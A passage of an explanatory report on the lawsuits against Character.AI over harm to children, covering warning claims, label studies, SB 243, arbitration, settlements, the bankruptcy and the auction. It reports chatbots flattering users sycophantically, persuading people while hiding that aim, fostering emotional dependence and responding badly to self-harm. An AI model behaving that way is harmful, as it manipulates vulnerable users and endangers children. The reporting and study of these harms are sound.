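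A warning claim makes it harder to treat a user's suicide as an unrelated event. If the company should have warned that the app could worsen suicidal thoughts, then suicide is the danger it should have warned about. The families would still have had to show that the company could have foreseen a suicide. Their lawyers cite a 2022 interview in which Shazeer said that someone training a therapist would want a bot that acted suicidal. This shows that he had thought about characters discussing suicide, but it is weak evidence that he foresaw a child dying.

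### Do reminders that a chatbot is not human work?

Recent experiments suggest that a notice like Character.AI's does very little to reduce a chatbot's influence on users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Participants saw either no label, a banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human", a warning that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, or that warning plus a statement that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

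The plain banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The fuller warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The fuller warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for by the chatbot, less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found something similar with political persuasion. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included trying to persuade them and hiding that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

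The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and almost everyone who saw the label remembered it. The families could have used this result to argue that a useful warning must describe the chatbot's effects on its users. The result would not have proved that such a warning protects children, since the participants were adults who each had a single short conversation about politics.

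Reminders might even hurt some users. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated (described in UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They do not reject reminders altogether. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to find the best wording and to study how reminders affect emotional dependence.

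How a chatbot talks may matter more than any label. *I am here for you* (2025) compared a chatbot that spoke like a friend with one that was open about being an AI. Young adolescents felt closer to the friendly one and trusted it more, though they found the two about equally helpful. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking behavior by an AI increased every measure of attachment, with the peak at a moderate level. Both results support a design-defect claim more than a failure-to-warn claim.

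None of this research tested a warning on children who had used a companion app for months. The research helps the families show that the disclaimer was inadequate, but it also helps the defence argue that no notice to the child would have worked. That argument does not apply to a warning to parents, because they are not attached to the chatbot and can act on the warning.

### What would a disclosure for children contain?

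California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires something close to the warning the Texas families wanted. Operators of companion chatbots must disclose that the chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, during a continuing conversation, remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal talk, including referrals to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

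Other laws focus on disclosing that a chatbot is not a person. Since November 2025, New York has required regular reminders that an AI companion is not human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the European Union has required providers to tell people they are talking to an AI since August 2, 2026.

The experiments give little reason to expect the identity reminders to help much. California's suitability notice is more promising, but an operator can comply without saying why the chatbot might be unsuitable. A better notice would warn parents, before their child starts using the app, that characters may produce sexual content or respond badly to talk of self-harm, and that the child may come to depend on them.

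A warning could also tell parents what to look for. Users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Those signs are more useful to a parent than a limit on hours, because the harm came from what users gave up for the chatbot. Nina's case suggests adding advice on how to help a dependent child stop.

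The child's version could be much shorter. It should say that no person is reading the chat, and that a child who is thinking about self-harm needs to tell someone who can help.

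## How did the cases proceed, and how did they end?

Of the five cases, only the Florida suit produced a known court ruling on a failure-to-warn claim. The parties to the Texas suit spent most of 2025 disputing whether a court could hear it, and the parties to the September 2025 suits settled in under four months.

### Arbitration in Texas

On March 10, 2025, Character Technologies asked the Texas court to send the case to arbitration, a private procedure in which an arbitrator decides it instead of a judge or jury. J.F.'s mother attached the motion to her Senate statement, *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025).

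The company argued that both children had accepted its terms of service when they opened their accounts. J.F. had ticked a box in July 2023, and B.R. had pressed a button beside a link to the terms in August 2024. The terms required arbitration of every dispute and let the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration clause was valid. Under Texas law, a child's contract stands until someone cancels it on the child's behalf, so the company argued that the children's age was an objection to the contract's validity, which only the arbitrator could consider. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, one of them in a case against Snap.

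The company also argued that the children could not cancel a contract while still enjoying its benefits. The families had alleged, as evidence of harm, that both children would go back to the app whenever they could. The company cited this as proof that they wanted to keep using the service. It added that someone had opened B.R.'s account on December 31, 2024, three weeks after the families sued.

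The motion would have been awkward for the company in a trial about warnings. To enforce the terms, the company had to argue that its sign-up screen gave a child "conspicuous notice" of a legal clause. If the screen could do that, the company could also have used it to give notice about sexual content or self-harm. The families faced a similar problem, because a child who clicks past the terms may also click past a warning.

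Dates in the motion also weaken J.F.'s claim. His family says he downloaded the app around April 2023, but the company says it had no mobile app until May 23 and that his account dates from July 1. If he started in April, he must have used the website, which Apple's age rating did not cover. B.R.'s account dates from August 19, 2024, when the rating had probably risen to 17+. The company conceded that both children might have used the service earlier without an account, or through accounts it had not found.

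Magistrate Judge Roy Payne sent the claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google to arbitration on April 23, 2025. MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) describes a brief order that referred only to reasons he had given orally.

### What J.F.'s mother told the Senate

A.F. told a Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025 that the company was trying to silence her. She said it relied on a contract that J.F. had supposedly signed at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company made clear that the family would face years of appeals if they did not agree to arbitrate, but refused to take part when they began an arbitration to void the contract. She also said the company had recently made J.F. give a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of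 the people treating him.

This is one side's account, but the motion supports what she says about the appeals. It notes that the company could appeal immediately if the judge refused arbitration, and that the case would have to stop until the appeal ended. The motion does not mention the $100 cap. If the terms contained an enforceable cap, the family could have recovered almost nothing even if it won every argument about warnings.

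*Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that one of the two families told the court around the start of October that it had won a partial award. The arbitrator had found that the child's claims fell outside the arbitration clause. The court then let those claims resume, as *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reported on October 21. The dispute over arbitration had taken six months and decided only who would hear the claims. The family was probably A.F.'s, since she had told the Senate about starting an arbitration.

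### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with characters. Those users could still make one-off stories and videos, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The ban went further than the adults-only recommendation the Texas families had wanted, because parents could not override it.

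The restriction suggests that the company had come to see these conversations as too risky for minors, or at least for itself. It was not a concession that the app had harmed the five children or that the company should have warned their parents, and it did not bind the company for the future. State attorneys general later called the restriction voluntary and wrote that it "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also objected that it applied only to users whom the company correctly identified as minors.

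### The settlements

On January 6, 2026, the parties in the Texas case jointly asked the court to pause it because they had reached a settlement. They expected the settlement to resolve similar cases too, according to *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (Mealey's, 2026). Filings the next day showed that the company, its two founders and Google had settled the Florida suit, and Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four cases in Texas, Colorado and New York. The five settled cases did not include the Virginia suit.

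The parties have not disclosed the settlement terms, and lawyers for the families and Character.AI declined to comment to Fortune (2026). The filings contain no admission of liability, according to a short news summary, Particle.news' *Google and Character.AI Reach Settlements in Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the defendants settled because of the warning claims, the design claims, or the cost and publicity of a trial.

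According to the Florida filing quoted by Dawn, the parties had reached "a mediated settlement in principle" in January, but they still had to finish the paperwork. The Florida judge dismissed that suit within days and, JURIST reported, gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or ask to reopen the case for good cause. Elsewhere the parties asked for pauses. In Colorado they told the court at the end of July that they had signed agreements but were still "awaiting necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement", according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026).

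The table shows how far each case got. The second Colorado number comes from Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

| Suit | Known rulings before the settlement | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Florida (Sewell Setzer), 6:24-cv-01903 | Failure to warn and most other claims survived a motion to dismiss | Dismissal in January 2026 |
| Texas (J.F. and B.R.), 2:24-cv-01014 | Arbitration ordered; one child's claims later returned to court | Request for a pause, January 2026 |
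| Colorado (Juliana Peralta), 1:25-cv-02907 | None | Signed agreement, reported July 2026 |
| Colorado (T.S.), 1:25-cv-02906 | None | Signed agreement, reported July 2026 |
| New York (Nina) | None | Request for a pause, January 2026 |

### Why a child's settlement may need a judge

A child cannot usually settle a lawsuit alone, so a parent or guardian agrees to the terms. But that adult may have a claim in the same case or need money quickly, and the lawyers' fees come out of the settlement. Federal judges therefore have "a special duty" to protect children who are parties to a case, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Petition to Approve Settlement and Compromise of Minor's Claim* (2026), issued in an unrelated case. A judge will typically consider whether the amount the child receives is fair.

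B.R., T.S. and Nina were still minors in January 2026. J.F., who was 17 when his mother sued in December 2024, had turned 18 and could probably agree for himself if he was well enough. The outstanding approval in Colorado presumably concerned T.S., because Juliana's parents were suing over her death.

The reviews protect children but take time. The company filed for bankruptcy less than eleven weeks after MLex reported that the Colorado approval was still pending.

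### Kentucky takes up the allegations

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, the day after news of the settlements broke. He accused the company of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. The suit was the first a state had brought over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

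The families' settlements could not end this case, because a family can give up only its own claims. A state that sues over misleading statements about safety can also show causation more easily, since it usually does not have to prove what a particular parent would have done with a better warning.

Bot Mutiny reports that Kentucky's complaint cites company records of more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 13, 2025, including over 2.1 million whose users had declared an age under 18. Given those declared ages, the company could hardly have argued that it did not expect children to use the app.

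### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. Colin Adams, the chief executive, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A court filing cited high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

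The lawsuits probably worsened Character.AI's finances, but the company was losing a great deal of money even without them. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself said the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

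Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology. The company also planned to sell the app and said it would wind down the platform if no sale went through.

### The states' conditions

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court what they expected of any buyer. They had been negotiating with the company over child safety and privacy but "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt. Their notice reserved their right to object and to bring enforcement actions, but it was not itself a lawsuit or a formal objection.

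Bot Mutiny lists the conditions. On safety, the states wanted:

- age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user types in
- restrictions on minors' open-ended chats
- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human

The states' other demands concerned data: a privacy program, advertising opt-outs that work across devices, limits on training models with users' chats, and a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale. Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield said in a release that the company had to remain accountable for failing to protect children (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*).

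None of these conditions would require a buyer to warn parents. The last safety condition comes closest, since the families had complained of false reassurance, but a company can stop calling an app safe without explaining its dangers. The states mostly asked for changes to the product, which protect children even if their parents never see a warning.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract the company drafted for buyers contained none of those conditions. Any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale.

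### The auction

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company set up on November 13, made the opening bid for the app, at $10 million. That month, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale, citing children's private data. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026), the judge let the bid stand on condition that the company reveal who was behind it, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

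On December 2 the company named Smirks and Pangs the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license for $20 million.

The sales still need the court's approval. The company's November notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), listed the hearing for December 3 and 4. Its later announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), gave new hearing dates of December 7 and 8 and an expected closing date of around December 31.

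The company promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. It can keep that promise only if its age records are accurate, and the states argue that it probably recorded many minors as adults because it did not properly check ages from 2022 through 2025.

### What "free and clear" could mean for families

According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". In general, a buyer on those terms gets the assets without the seller's debts, so people with claims against the seller must seek payment from the sale money and whatever else the seller has left.

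Any family whose settlement the company had not fully paid by October 12 would probably have to wait with the other creditors. The two winning bids include $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's reported debts even before bankruptcy costs, so ordinary creditors may well get only part of what they are owed. A bankrupt company can also try to recover some payments made in the 90 days before filing. That could affect a Colorado payment made in August or September, though probably not one from Google or an insurer. Whether the families had been paid is not public.

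Families who have not yet sued are in a weaker position. If the company harmed their child before the sale, the buyer will argue that the court's sale order protects it, and the old company may have little money left. The families might reply that they did not get proper notice of the sale. That argument worked for some drivers after General Motors' 2009 bankruptcy. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the sale order could not block their claims over a faulty ignition switch against the company that bought GM's business. The ruling does not bind a Delaware court, and Character.AI's dangers were much better publicized than the switch defect.

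A child harmed after the sale could sue the new owner for its own conduct. Given the lawsuits and the states' notice, that owner could not plausibly deny knowing about the danger.

### Why Google's position differs

Chapter 11 normally pauses lawsuits only against the company that filed, and Google is not bankrupt. A free-and-clear sale also does not wipe out claims against someone else. Google was a party to the settlements, so the families can hold it to whatever it promised. The bankruptcy may cost them nothing if Google agreed to cover the full amounts, but if it agreed to pay only a share, the rest depends on the bankrupt company or its insurers.

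New claimants could also sue Google or the two founders, who have not been reported bankrupt either. They would have to prove more than in a suit against the app's maker, because Google denies any role in designing or managing the app. The Florida judge let the main claims against Google go forward, but no court decided whether they were true. Because Character Technologies is selling everything it owns, a future family's chance of being paid may depend on proving those claims against Google.
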